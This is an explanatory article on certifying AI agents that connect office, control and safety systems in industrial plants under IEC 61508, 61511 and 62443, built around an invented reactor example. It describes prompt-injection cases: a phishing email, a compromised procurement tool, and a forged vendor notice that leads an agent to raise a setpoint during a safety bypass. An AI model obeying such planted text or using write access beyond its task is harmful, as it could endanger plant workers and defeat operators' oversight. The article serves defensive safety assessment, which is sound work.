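# Certifying AI agents that connect systems of different safety criticality

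## Control systems, safety systems and AI agents

An industrial plant, such as a refinery or a chemical works, uses several kinds of computer. Office computers handle email and purchasing. Control computers keep temperatures, pressures and flows near the values that operators choose, and safety computers shut equipment down when a measurement passes a dangerous limit. Engineers call the office side information technology (IT) and use the term operational technology (OT) for the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. They have long kept these groups of computers apart, and assessors certify them against different standards, chiefly the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508 for functional safety and IEC 62443 for industrial security.

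An AI agent is software in which a model, usually a language model, chooses and carries out actions through tools. One agent can read an email in the office, look up a pump's history in the plant's data store and change a setting on the pump. A bridging agent is one that can read from or act on systems certified to different levels. It connects systems that assessors examined separately, and it is not obvious what a certificate for it should cover.

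### The layers of a plant

The Purdue model is a common way to sort a plant's computers into levels by their distance from the physical process. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies.

| Level | Name | Typical equipment |
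|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors |
| 1 | Local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units |
| 2 | Local supervisory | Operator screens, distributed control systems |
| 3 | Site-wide supervisory | Historians (databases of past measurements), production management systems |
| 4 and 5 | Enterprise and business networks | Email, purchasing, business analysis |

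*SP 800-82r3*, the 2023 guide to OT security from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends firewalls that permit connections only between neighbouring levels. An office computer at Level 4 then has no direct path to anything at Level 2 or below. A unidirectional gateway is stricter, because it lets data through in only one direction. Placed between Levels 2 and 3, it can shield the controllers from an attack that has already succeeded at a higher level. NIST accepts that cost and business needs often force some connections between the office and the plant, and treats each one as an added risk.

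Levels 0 to 2 hold most of the process control system, which runs the plant in normal operation. Its basic unit is the control loop. A sensor measures a value, such as the temperature of a reactor, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a setpoint, the target value, and works out a correction, which an actuator such as a cooling valve applies. The cycle repeats every few milliseconds in some loops and every few minutes in others. Operators seldom need to move the valve themselves, because the controller adjusts it when they change the setpoint. In a large plant, a supervisory computer sends setpoints to many controllers. Anyone who can write setpoints can therefore steer the process without changing the controllers' programs.

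The safety instrumented system (SIS) has the narrower job of bringing the plant to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit that engineers fixed in advance. Each of its functions typically has a sensor, a logic solver (the computer that decides whether to act) and a final element such as a shut-off valve. Most of the time, an SIS does nothing visible. Its protection depends on independence, meaning that a failure in one function cannot disable or corrupt another. For example, a fault that makes the process control system overheat a reactor must not also stop the SIS from shutting the reactor down.

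According to NIST, engineers historically built the safety instrumented system (SIS) with no link to the rest of the controls. Some newer designs combine the two in an integrated control and safety system, partly so that the SIS can send information to the process control system. The SIS must still meet IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industries, but an agent with an account on the control side might now be able to reach it through the connection between the two.

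### Safety and security

The two standards deal with different causes of harm. Functional safety concerns malfunction. The IEC's Electropedia entry *functional safety* (2013) defines it as the part of overall safety that depends on units operating correctly in response to their inputs. The introductory *IEC61508 Guide* gives the example of a protection device that uses a thermal sensor in an electric motor's windings to cut the power before the motor can overheat. If the sensor breaks or the device has a design fault, functional safety has failed.

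Security concerns people who interfere with a system, and CISA defines it by the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. If an intruder raises the motor's cut-out temperature, the motor burns out even though the device still works as set.

Safety and security are graded on separate scales. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for how reliably a safety function must work, with 4 the strictest. IEC 62443 defines security levels (SLs) from 0 to 4 for how capable an attacker the protection must withstand. The two scales are not interchangeable, and a function at SIL 3 may have no protection against a competent intruder.

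A SIL applies to the whole safety function, from sensor to valve. According to the equipment maker's documentation in PLCnext's *Security levels*, an SL relates to a zone (a group of assets with shared security requirements) or a conduit (a controlled path between zones). Because neither scale is simply a product rating, it would make little sense to call an AI agent "SIL 2" or "SL 3" without naming the function it serves or the zone it sits in.

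Safety and security can also conflict. Locking a user out after three wrong passwords is ordinary practice in an office, but it could be dangerous on a screen an operator needs in an emergency. NIST's rule for such conflicts is that a security measure is unacceptable if it impairs safety.

Safety and security are hard to separate in practice when a system includes an AI agent. An agent may send a wrong setpoint because the model misread a data sheet, which is a malfunction, or because someone planted an instruction in the data sheet, which is an attack. The controller receives the same command in both cases, and an assessor who looks only for malfunctions or only for attacks will miss some of the ways it could arise.

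### How an agent gets its reach

A language model by itself only produces text. External tools, external data, memory and a planning workflow turn it into an agent, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and five partner agencies.

In a typical agent, the surrounding software gives the model a task and a list of tools, each with a short description. The model produces a structured request, for example to call a setpoint tool with the name of a control loop and a new value. The software makes the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next request. This continues until the task is finished or something stops it.

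An agent's tool list determines which calls it can make, and its credentials (the accounts, keys or tokens it presents to other systems) determine which of those calls succeed. An agent with a setpoint tool cannot change anything on the control system if its account there is read-only. An agent with a general command line and an administrator's password can do things that nobody listed. The same model can therefore be used in both a harmless agent and a dangerous one. ASD's ACSC also says that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

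The content an agent reads can also affect what it does. Emails, documents and search results enter the same input as the agent's instructions, so the agent can wrongly follow text in them as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. ASD's ACSC gives the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

The same guidance gives a longer, hypothetical scenario about a procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and reviews its permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and so gains all of the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. The organisation had classed the tool as low-risk, although compromising it put everything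 the agent could access at risk.

Testing an agent is a less reliable guide to its later behaviour than testing a relay. CISA notes that developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, and ASD's ACSC warns that prompts that appear identical can lead to different actions. For now, ASD's ACSC advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

### Three kinds of bridging

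Bridging agents differ greatly in what they can do to a plant, and it helps to separate reading, advising and writing.

A *read-only* agent receives data from the plant and sends nothing back. CISA prefers designs in which the OT network pushes data outward, so that the AI system never has a standing connection into it. Where a unidirectional gateway enforces this, the model's output cannot travel back through the gateway, even if the model malfunctions. Some risk remains on the office side, because network diagrams and safety documentation are useful to attackers. This arrangement is also the closest to current practice as CISA describes it, with predictive models at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at the business levels, potentially working on exported data.

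An *advisory* agent makes a recommendation, and a person decides whether to act on it. Krans and Idzikowski (2026), in *Agentic AI in OT*, describe an agent that finds that a machine's failures follow its operating cycles rather than the calendar, and recommends a new maintenance schedule. An operator reviews the evidence. The agent sends no commands to the equipment, but it still influences the equipment through the operator. How much protection the review gives depends on whether the operator really checks the evidence. CISA warns that false information may reach decision-makers, and that staff may come to rely on AI and lose the skill to work without it. It adds that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

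A *writing* agent itself changes setpoints or even control logic. CISA advises caution with such agents because a problem can escalate before operators know of it, and it wants a person in the loop for most active control. Krans and Idzikowski, who work for an industrial integrator, expect agents to move from monitoring to recommendation to autonomous action, with most deployments still at the start. They ask who owns the boundary between a recommendation and an action. This matters in practice because the boundary may be a single permission on one account. An agent that has only given advice is still a writing agent if its credentials allow it to write.

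One agent can also combine all three. ASD's ACSC suggests dividing the work among separate agents with roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", which would at least let an assessor treat them differently.

### What a certificate is

Certification means that an outside party assesses something against stated requirements and confirms in writing that it meets them. The word has less legal weight than many buyers assume. According to *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), a guide from an industry group called the 61508 Association, anyone may issue a certificate on any subject, with as much or as little testing as they like. The usual remedy is accreditation, in which a national body checks the certifier's competence and impartiality, but accreditation is voluntary in functional safety.

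The IEC writes the standards but does not issue certificates. The foreword to its *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of the software part of IEC 61508, explains that the IEC leaves conformity assessment to independent certification bodies. IEC 61508 does not require anyone to obtain a certificate, but it does require an independent assessment, and a safety manual for any element that a manufacturer claims is compliant. Although Intertek sells certification, its *What IEC 61508 Certificates Really Mean* (2026) confirms that certification is optional and warns that a misread certificate can add risk.

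The object of a certificate is the thing that the certifier assessed. The 61508 Association wants the certificate to identify the object down to its hardware and software versions, and to state the safety functions, scope and limitations. ISASecure, the certification arm of the International Society of Automation, runs separate schemes under IEC 62443 for components, whole systems, suppliers' development processes and operating sites. In functional safety, Risknowlogy's *Independent Certification Body* also describes certification of people's competence and software tools.

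The site scheme is ISASecure's newest programme and the most relevant to a bridging agent. ISASecure's *Automation and Control System Security Assurance (ACSSA) Certification* took effect on 17 February 2026, and Instsignpost (2026), a trade blog, reported the first approved certification body in June. An assessor examines an installed control system together with the owner's policies, staff training and service providers. A successful owner receives a three-year certificate, subject to periodic checks. The owner chooses the scope, but must be fully accountable for all hardware and software inside it and for every point where it communicates with the outside. This is difficult when an agent's model runs on another company's servers, because the owner must answer for software that someone else operates and may update or, if the agent is left out of the scope, for the connection through which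 it acts.

A certificate's scope can also mislead by leaving something out. The 61508 Association describes a manufacturer whose level sensor depends on software, but who asks the certifier to leave the software part of IEC 61508 out of the assessment. The certifier should refuse the certificate, because nobody has established that the sensor as a whole complies. A manufacturer could make a similar request for an agent, asking the certifier to assess the software that passes commands to the plant but not the model that chooses them.

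### An invented example

The following plant is invented. A chemical company runs a reactor that its process control system holds at a setpoint of 80 °C. A separate SIS, with its own temperature sensor, shuts off the feed at 110 °C. The company installs a maintenance agent on its office network, with a model that an outside supplier hosts, and gives it four abilities:

- It reads the maintenance department's email and the documents that equipment vendors send.
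- It queries the historian at Level 3.
- It changes setpoints in the process control system at Level 2.
- It drafts requests to bypass SIS functions during repairs.

A bypass temporarily switches off a safety function so that a technician can replace a sensor without shutting down the plant. The agent has no account on the SIS. A shift supervisor approves each bypass request, and a technician applies the bypass by hand. The agent reads from the historian, advises on the SIS and writes to the process control system.

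This can save a lot of work. For example, a vendor emails a notice that a batch of temperature sensors drifts with age. The agent finds in the plant's data that the reactor's SIS sensor is from that batch, drafts a request to bypass it while it is replaced, and lowers the reactor's setpoint during the repair. But if the notice is forged or the agent misreads a figure, the agent might instead raise the setpoint to 120 °C after the supervisor has signed a bypass that looked reasonable. For the next two hours, the only automatic protection against overheating would be a control loop with the wrong setpoint.

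No component failed in this scenario. The SIS and the process control system may each hold a valid certificate, and there may be no cable between them. The agent influenced one through a network account and the other through a supervisor's signature. A certifier must first decide whether to assess the model, the agent with its tools and credentials, the links between the agent and the plant, or everything the agent can reach.

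## Mixed safety and non-safety software under IEC 61508

An IEC 61508 analysis starts with a hazard in the plant and then identifies the equipment that protects against it. The standard applies to software only where a safety function depends on that software. To assess a bridging agent under the standard, an assessor therefore has to determine which safety functions the agent can affect, and how.

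### From hazard to safety integrity level

IEC 61508 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report also known as TR 5469, repeats the definition. In the invented plant, the hazard is an overheating reactor. Engineers estimate how often it would cause harm and how severe the harm would be, then compare the result with the risk they can tolerate. If the risk is too high, good practice is to make the design inherently safer, then add protective devices, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. Functional safety concerns the protective devices.

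A safety function achieves or maintains a safe state for one specific hazardous event, such as by shutting off the feed when the reactor reaches 110 °C. The company has to derive each function's SIL from its own risk analysis, because IEC 61508 does not assign SILs to particular functions. Suppose the control loop lets the reactor overheat once in ten years, and the company will tolerate one runaway reaction in 5,000 years. The shut-off may then fail on at most one demand in 500, which puts it at SIL 2.

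A demand is an event that requires a safety function to act. If demands occur no more than once a year, the standard uses the average probability that the function fails dangerously when needed. If the function acts more often or continuously, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
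|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The lower ends of the SIL 4 bands are also the lowest failure targets allowed for a single safety system. According to the IEC, they represent what relatively complex systems, such as programmable ones, can currently achieve.

An agent can change the SIL a plant needs without access to the SIS. If its setpoint changes made the reactor overheat once a year instead of once in ten years, the shut-off would have to fail on no more than one demand in 5,000, and the company would need SIL 3. The SIS would no longer be good enough for the plant, even though it had not changed and its certificate was still accurate.

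### Random failures and systematic faults

Nobody can predict when a piece of hardware will wear out, but engineers can measure a failure rate across many identical relays and use it in calculations. Software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove them. If a programmer types 1100 instead of 110 as the trip temperature, the function will fail on every demand, and so will an identical backup.

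The IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, so by convention a developer who has met all the standard's requirements for a function may treat the target failure figure as achieved. *Systematic capability* measures confidence in an element's protection against systematic failures, on a scale from SC 1 to SC 4 that corresponds to the four SILs. Developers achieve it through written specifications, traceable designs, reviews and tests, with stricter techniques at the higher levels. The 61508 Association's guide for software assessors (2023) lists semi-formal methods as highly recommended for software requirements at SIL 3, and formal (mathematical) methods at SIL 4. An element whose systematic capability is too low for a safety function can still be used in it if the developer combines it with other elements so that the combination is adequate.

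An agent's mistakes are best classed as systematic failures, though this is inferred from the definitions and the mistakes also resemble random failures. Because a language model's output varies randomly, the same request may produce a correct setpoint nine times and a wrong one the tenth, and a tester can measure how often this happens. However, the cause is not worn hardware, so replacing the server would not help. Someone would have to change the model, its instructions or the software around it. An error rate measured on one set of inputs may not hold for others, least of all for inputs that an attacker has chosen, so a company cannot simply look up an agent's test score in the SIL table.

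### The rule for mixed software

Much industrial software does several jobs, and only some of them concern safety. The 61508 Association sets out how IEC 61508 treats such mixtures:

- If software performs both safety and non-safety functions, all of it counts as safety-related, unless the design shows adequate independence between them.
- If software performs safety functions of different SILs, all of it counts as belonging to the highest SIL, again unless the design shows adequate independence.

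Software functions can interfere with one another. A fault in a program that draws trend charts might overwrite the memory that holds a trip limit, and the trip would then fail even though its own code was correct. The guide therefore also advises developers to keep the safety-related part as small and simple as they can.

IEC 61508 judges independence by probability, according to *A safety concept for a wind power mixed-criticality embedded system* (Perez, Gonzalez et al.). A failure that affects both the higher- and lower-criticality parts must be sufficiently unlikely compared with the highest SIL involved. The paper adds that the standard neither directly supports nor forbids mixed systems, so the developer must supply the evidence.

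The rule applies only to software within the scope of IEC 61508, which covers software that forms part of a safety-related system or is used to develop one. A maintenance agent on an office server, with no account on the SIS, is outside that scope. It comes into scope if a designer builds it into a safety function, runs it on the same computer as one, or uses it to write one.

Coming into scope would have severe consequences for an agent. If it counted as safety-related software at SIL 2, its model would be a pre-existing software element. A guide from The 61508 Association describes three routes to acceptance for such elements. The guide does not discuss language models, but it is fairly clear where one would fail.

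The first route is for software that its supplier developed under IEC 61508 from the start. Training a model on large amounts of text does not follow that development process.

Another route relies on a record of successful use. The owner needs auditable counts of copies in service, a database of faults, evidence that fault density is falling, and past use similar to the planned use. A supplier that replaces its model every few months interrupts that record. Millions of hours of office work would also be weak evidence of how the model would perform in a reactor.

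The remaining route is to assess software after it was developed without following the standard. This requires a precise design specification, reviewing and testing all parts of the code, and identifying every credible failure mechanism. Nobody can currently review billions of learned weights this way.

### Could an agent show non-interference?

Since an agent is unlikely to qualify at any SIL, its owner would have to rely on independence. According to The 61508 Association, the developer must show either that the safety and non-safety elements are completely independent or that any violation of that independence is under control. An annex to the software part of IEC 61508 describes techniques for separating software elements on a single computer, both in space and in time.

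*Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) defines spatial isolation to mean that one application must not change data that another uses. It defines temporal isolation to mean that one application must not make another malfunction by blocking a shared resource or using up its execution time. Memory-protection hardware can provide spatial isolation. For temporal isolation, IEC 61508 recommends techniques including fixed cyclic schedules, time-triggered schedules and monitoring of processor time, according to *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (2022).

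Perez and colleagues show how difficult this is even with conventional software. Their wind-turbine controller runs supervision, an operator interface and overspeed protection on one multicore processor. A hypervisor, which runs several separate software environments on one machine, gives each program its own memory and fixed time slots. The assessment of spatial isolation was positive. Isolating the programs' timing was harder because a heavy load in one could slow another through memory and cache that they shared. The designers estimated and measured the largest delay, and added watchdog timers that put the turbine in a safe state if a program missed its deadline. Imperfect isolation might therefore stop the turbine unnecessarily, but should not make the turbine unsafe.

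The annex has conventional programs in mind, so what follows applies its ideas to an agent by inference.

A hosted model runs on a supplier's servers, and the safety instrumented system (SIS) runs on its own logic solver. They share no processor or memory, so the agent cannot accidentally overwrite a trip limit in the way that a trend-chart program on the same computer might. On this narrow point, the agent is better separated from the safety software than the wind turbine's operator interface is.

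There is much less separation inside the agent, because any part of the model's input can influence any part of its output. If the agent also keeps notes from one task to the next, an error in those notes can affect a setpoint days later. An owner could stop data from passing between tasks by running a separate copy of the agent, with its own notes, for each task, but identical models would still share the same systematic faults. ISO/IEC lists the "non-separability of particular system behaviour" among the problems of verifying AI.

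Memory protection stops a program from changing data it has no permission to change, but an agent with a setpoint account has permission. When it lowers the reactor temperature, it does what spatial isolation forbids, using access that the owner deliberately granted. Its independence from the safety instrumented system (SIS) depends on having no write access to that system, whether through its own account, an engineer's open session or a password in a file it can read. An administrator can widen an account's permissions in a minute, unlike a hypervisor's partitions, which are part of a fixed design. A claim of independence would therefore have to treat those permissions as part of the certified configuration.

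A model's response time varies with the length of its answer and the load on the supplier's servers, and nobody can guarantee a maximum over an ordinary internet service. These delays do not matter as long as the SIS never waits for the agent. But an agent stuck in a loop could send a controller thousands of queries, so its connection would need a rate limit.

**Messages.** Safety engineers often treat a network as a "black channel", meaning they assume nothing about its reliability and check every message on arrival. *Jiao* (2026) describes a robot that treats the link between its safety-related and other software this way. Each message carries a checksum to detect corruption, a sequence number to detect repeated or reordered messages, and a timestamp to detect delay. Persistent corruption or delay triggers a safe stop. These checks catch faults in transmission, but they don't detect wrong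 values. If an agent sends 120 °C when it should send 80 °C, the message will pass all three checks.

Therefore, only a check on content can catch a command that is well-formed but wrong. The 61508 Association expects safety software to protect its operating parameters against invalid, out-of-range or untimely values and against unauthorised changes. A command checker, a conventional program that allows or blocks each command from the agent, could apply similar limits on the control side and so control a violation of independence. It would easily block a setpoint of 120 °C. A setpoint of 95 °C is harder to judge because it might be acceptable in normal operation but dangerous during a bypass, so the checker would need the plant's current state as an input.

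An owner can plausibly show that the SIS is independent of the agent, provided that the agent has no write route to it, but probably cannot show that the agent's own functions are independent of one another. If one of those functions became part of a safety function, the whole agent would therefore take on the safety function's SIL. The standard also requires an analysis of non-interference, but it is unclear how anyone can establish that the analysis was done well. Ladkin (2013) raised this problem about ordinary software in *Separating critical software modules from non-critical software modules*, and it remains even when the argument for independence is good.

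### Process control and the SIS under IEC 61511

IEC 61511 applies the same principles to the process industries, and normally calls for the safety instrumented system (SIS) to be separate from the process control system. The IEC's 2026 pack of the standard still contains the 2016 edition of the main part, with a 2017 amendment, so it adds no rules on agents.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) gives five reasons for separating the control system from the safety instrumented system (SIS). Separation reduces failures that hit both systems at once, lets engineers change the control system without disturbing the SIS, makes the SIS easier to validate and assess, supports access security, and cuts the analysis the owner has to do. It has to extend along the whole safety function, including the wiring.

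In practice, plants differ in how far they separate the logic solvers:

- In an *air-gapped* design, the two systems have separate networks, workstations and engineering software, and often different suppliers.
- An *interfaced* design adds a simple data link between them.
- An *integrated* design keeps separate logic solvers but puts them on a common network, sometimes with one engineering workstation for both.
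- A *common* design runs control and safety functions in the same logic solver.

The Association described air gaps as a legacy concept and integrated designs as increasingly widespread. In an integrated or common design, the supplier builds independence into the equipment, for example by using different hardware and software for the two functions, and a third party certifies it. The owner must still keep the engineering separate.

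An agent could most easily undermine the access protection on a shared engineering workstation, which normally prevents anyone from changing the SIS by mistake. If the agent works inside the session of an engineer who has logged in to both the SIS and the non-safety system, the protection does not distinguish the agent from the engineer. Only the agent's instructions then keep it from changing the SIS, and text in its input may override them.

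The 61508 Association warns that the same person or team may end up engineering and maintaining both the safety and non-safety systems, and prefers separate engineers, documents and test procedures. Similar separation seems reasonable for agents. If one agent writes both the control logic and the trip logic for a reactor, the same mistake about the reactor could enter both, even if different engineers sign them off. Using two agents built on the same model would reduce this risk only a little.

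The control system also changes far more often than the SIS, and an agent that adjusts setpoints would increase the difference. For the equipment, IEC 61511 sensibly lets the control system change freely because the SIS will protect against the consequences. That reasoning is weaker when the agent also influences when the SIS is in service, as the maintenance agent does through its bypass requests.

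### The agent as a development tool

An agent with no connection to a running plant can still affect safety if it helps to write the software that runs there. IEC 61508 has rules for *off-line support tools*, such as compilers and test programs. An off-line tool supports some phase of software development and cannot directly influence the safety system while it runs. The 61508 Association explains the standard's three classes, to which an agent's tasks can be matched:

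- **T1** tools produce nothing that can contribute to the executable code. A text editor is a T1 tool, and so, probably, is an agent that helps to word a requirement.
- **T2** tools help to test or verify. Their errors can leave a defect undetected but cannot create one. An agent that reviews trip logic for mistakes would belong here.
- **T3** tools produce output that can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code of the safety system. A compiler is the usual example. An agent that writes controller code would also be a T3 tool.

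The T3 class also covers data, so an agent that enters trip temperatures in a configuration file is a T3 tool even if it never writes program code.

A developer who uses a T3 tool needs documentation that clearly defines its behaviour, an assessment of how it might fail, and evidence that it conforms to its specification. The validation record lists the version, the functions tested, the test cases and the results. Each new version needs fresh qualification. According to the guide, one cannot assume that a new version of a complex tool is free of new faults. The developer must also be able to reconstruct any earlier configuration of the software.

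Compilers can meet these demands because they have a language definition to conform to. A language model has no comparable specification of the correct output for "write the shutdown logic for this reactor". The supplier of a hosted model may also change or withdraw it. A developer can store the code that the agent produced and rebuild the controller software from it, but may be unable to run the same agent again to trace the source of an error.

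Checking the agent's output is the more promising approach. Under the guide, developers can reduce the effect of tool failures by restricting how the tool is used, checking its output or using a second, different tool. The developer would treat the agent's code as a draft from an unqualified programmer and put it through the same specification, review and testing as any other safety code, which takes back some of the time saved. This approach works best with a limited programming language. Safety-certified controllers can often be programmed only in a restricted language, and engineers can then follow IEC 61511 for the application program. If the agent writes in a general language such as C, the full requirements of IEC 61508 apply.

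The draft third edition of the standard places more emphasis on such checks. It defines *direct verification* of a tool's output as verification that depends on no other software tool, and *indirect verification* as verification that depends on other tools or takes place after integration with the rest of the system. Verification is direct if an engineer reads code the agent wrote line by line, and indirect if a second agent reviews it, in which case the second agent might itself need assessment as a T2 tool. The IEC has also drafted a mandatory annex on confidence in support tools, which covers how tools are classified in their context of use, how they were developed, their usage history and the evidence required.

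All of this depends on the tool being off-line. An agent that writes a file for an engineer to review and load into the controller counts as off-line. If the same agent has a password to load the file itself, it can directly influence the running system, and the tool rules no longer cover the agent.

### Usage levels and classes for AI

KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article for a German commission on occupational safety and standards, found no usable information on AI in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. TR 5469 was an attempt to fill that gap, but as a technical report it offers guidance and sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI as a development tool.

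The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023) sorts uses of AI into levels by their influence on safety. The table paraphrases these levels, with examples inferred for the invented plant.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, where it can make automated decisions | An agent decides when to shut off the feed |
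| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system, without automated decisions | An agent diagnoses faults in the SIS sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can make automated decisions | An agent writes the trip logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions by the function | An agent helps to develop a display of sensor faults |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with a possible indirect effect on it | An agent changes the reactor's setpoint |
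| D | Outside the safety function and without effect on it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | An agent summarises exported data on energy use |

Level C fits the maintenance agent best. The draft's example of Level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, which a setpoint change can do. Drafting bypass requests also seems to belong at Level C, as long as people make the decision. The agent would reach Level D only if the owner removed both abilities. An agent behind a unidirectional gateway might still be at Level C if staff used its advice to decide on bypasses.

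The other half of the scheme sorts AI technology into classes:

- **Class I** technology can be developed and reviewed under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II** technology cannot fully meet those standards, but engineers can still identify the properties it needs and methods that achieve them.
- **Class III** technology cannot meet those standards, and no such set of properties and methods is known.

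For technology that cannot comply directly, ISO/IEC describes a procedure that divides an AI system into three stages (acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs) and derives acceptance criteria for each.

The published material does not say which class a language-model agent belongs to, so the classification here is an inference. Class I is implausible for the same reasons that the model does not qualify as pre-existing software. Class II is conceivable for a narrow component. If a model only sorts alarm messages into five categories, engineers can describe the expected inputs, measure its errors and send uncertain cases to a person. An agent that reads arbitrary email and chooses among many actions most likely belongs in Class III if anyone places it inside a safety function. It has no prior specification, limited test coverage and unpredictable behavior, all of which ISO/IEC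 names as obstacles to verifying AI. The conventional programs around the agent, such as a command checker, can remain in Class I.

A model's class can also change. In the article for KAN, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of the German Institute for Occupational Safety and Health criticised a draft of the scheme because the classes depended only on compliance with safety standards and ignored the technology's own features. On that basis, new verification methods could move an agent from Class III to Class II without any change to the agent. Steimers and Bömer also objected that the usage levels ignore the actual risk of the whole system. In the invented plant, for example, an agent that moves a setpoint by half a degree and one that can raise it to 120 °C during a bypass are both at Level C, so an assessor would still need the hazard analysis to tell them apart.

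### The third edition

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force. Voting on Part 2, which covers hardware, and on the final draft of Part 1, which covers general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026. The IEC's project entry still lists Part 1 as in development. The changes to Part 2 include added requirements on common cause failures, in which one cause disables several elements. The IEC registered the final draft of Part 3, which covers software, in June 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

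The IEC's draft of Part 3 contains no detailed rules on AI, only a reference in the scope to outside guidance. The scope now also names "software technology classes", which correspond to the classes in TR 5469.

The drafts of Parts 1 and 3 differ on how far that scope extends. Part 1 applies the standard to Class I, and to Class II in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It mentions Class III only in a note, which allows SILs for the *hardware* that runs such software. Part 3, however, lists Classes I, II and III together as software to which it applies. The mismatch may be an editing error, since the two drafts also give different clause numbers for the definitions of the classes, and one of the numbers in Part 1 is that of the definition of direct verification in the draft of Part 4. The IEC's public summary of the final Part 1 mentions a clarification on AI but does not list the classes,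 so the scope will remain unclear until the final text is published.

For a language-model agent, it may matter less than it seems whether the final text includes Class III. If it doesn't, the standard will offer no way to give the agent's software a SIL. If it does, the agent will face specification, review and testing requirements that it cannot currently meet. A certifier would be wise to refuse an agent inside a safety function in either case.

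For Class II, much depends on TS 22440, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a series being written by a joint group of AI and functional safety experts. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as a guide for developers who use AI in safety functions, with methods for reducing the risks. It covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469. The series was unfinished in the spring of 2026, so developers with Class II components could not yet rely on a complete set of documents. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, the examples volume, closed on 11 April.

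The draft of Part 1 also requires the hazard and risk analysis to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions, which matters for bridging agents even when they stay outside every safety function. If a forged vendor notice could lead the maintenance agent to request a bypass and raise a setpoint, the company would have to include that in its analysis of the reactor. The draft does not specify how to prevent the forgery or limit the agent's access, but refers to IEC 62443 for this and to IEC TR 63069 for coordination between safety and security.

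## Zones and conduits under IEC 62443

An IEC 61508 analysis starts from a hazard, whereas an IEC 62443 analysis starts from the equipment an attacker might reach and the paths that lead to it. The IEC 62443 series suits a bridging agent better because it has rules for connecting systems that need different amounts of protection. However, those rules classify each part of a plant as equipment, a user or a communication path, and an agent has features of all three.

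### The parts that matter for an agent

Four parts of the series are most relevant:

- Part 3-2, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), covers risk assessment and the division of a plant into zones and conduits.
- Part 3-3, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), lists technical requirements for whole control systems.
- Part 4-1 covers how a supplier develops a product, from design and coding to patches and end of life.
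- Part 4-2 adapts the requirements of Part 3-3 to four types of component: software applications, embedded devices, host devices and network devices.

A Part 3-2 analysis begins with the *system under consideration*, which is the set of control-system assets that make up a complete automation solution. Every asset in it belongs to a zone or a conduit. Owners may group assets into zones by criticality, function, location, required access or responsible organisation. A *channel* is a single communication link between assets. A conduit is a group of channels that connects zones and has one set of security requirements. An *external network* is connected to the system but is not part of it.

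### Security levels

The table describes the threat at each level and follows Cisco's guide *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* (2024). Cisco sells network equipment to industrial plants.

| Level | Threat | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 0 | No protection needed | – | – | – | – |
| SL 1 | Casual or coincidental events | – | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | Deliberate attack | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
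| SL 3 | Deliberate attack | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Deliberate attack | Sophisticated | Extensive | Specific | High |

Rockwell Automation's *The Ultimate Guide to IEC 62443 for OT Security* distinguishes three kinds of security level. The *target* level (SL-T) is what the owner wants for a zone or conduit. The *capability* level (SL-C) is the most that a product or system can provide, and the *achieved* level (SL-A) is what the owner has verified in the installed plant. If a company sets a target of SL 3 and buys controllers capable of SL 3, but all the technicians share one password, the achieved level will be lower than 3.

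A component does not have to reach the target security level by itself. IEC 62443 allows compensating countermeasures, which designers should document, such as a firewall in front of an old controller that cannot authenticate its users. A command checker could similarly compensate for some of a model's weaknesses.

Part 3-3 groups its detailed requirements under seven *foundational requirements*, and an owner can also set a different level for each of the seven. The questions in the table apply the seven to the maintenance agent in the invented plant.

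| Foundational requirement | Question for the maintenance agent |
|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | Can the control system tell that a request comes from the agent? |
| Use control | Is the agent's account allowed to change this setpoint? |
| System integrity | Has anyone altered the agent's software, or its messages in transit? |
| Data confidentiality | Who can read the plant data that the agent sends to its model? |
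| Restricted data flow | With which zones can the agent exchange data? |
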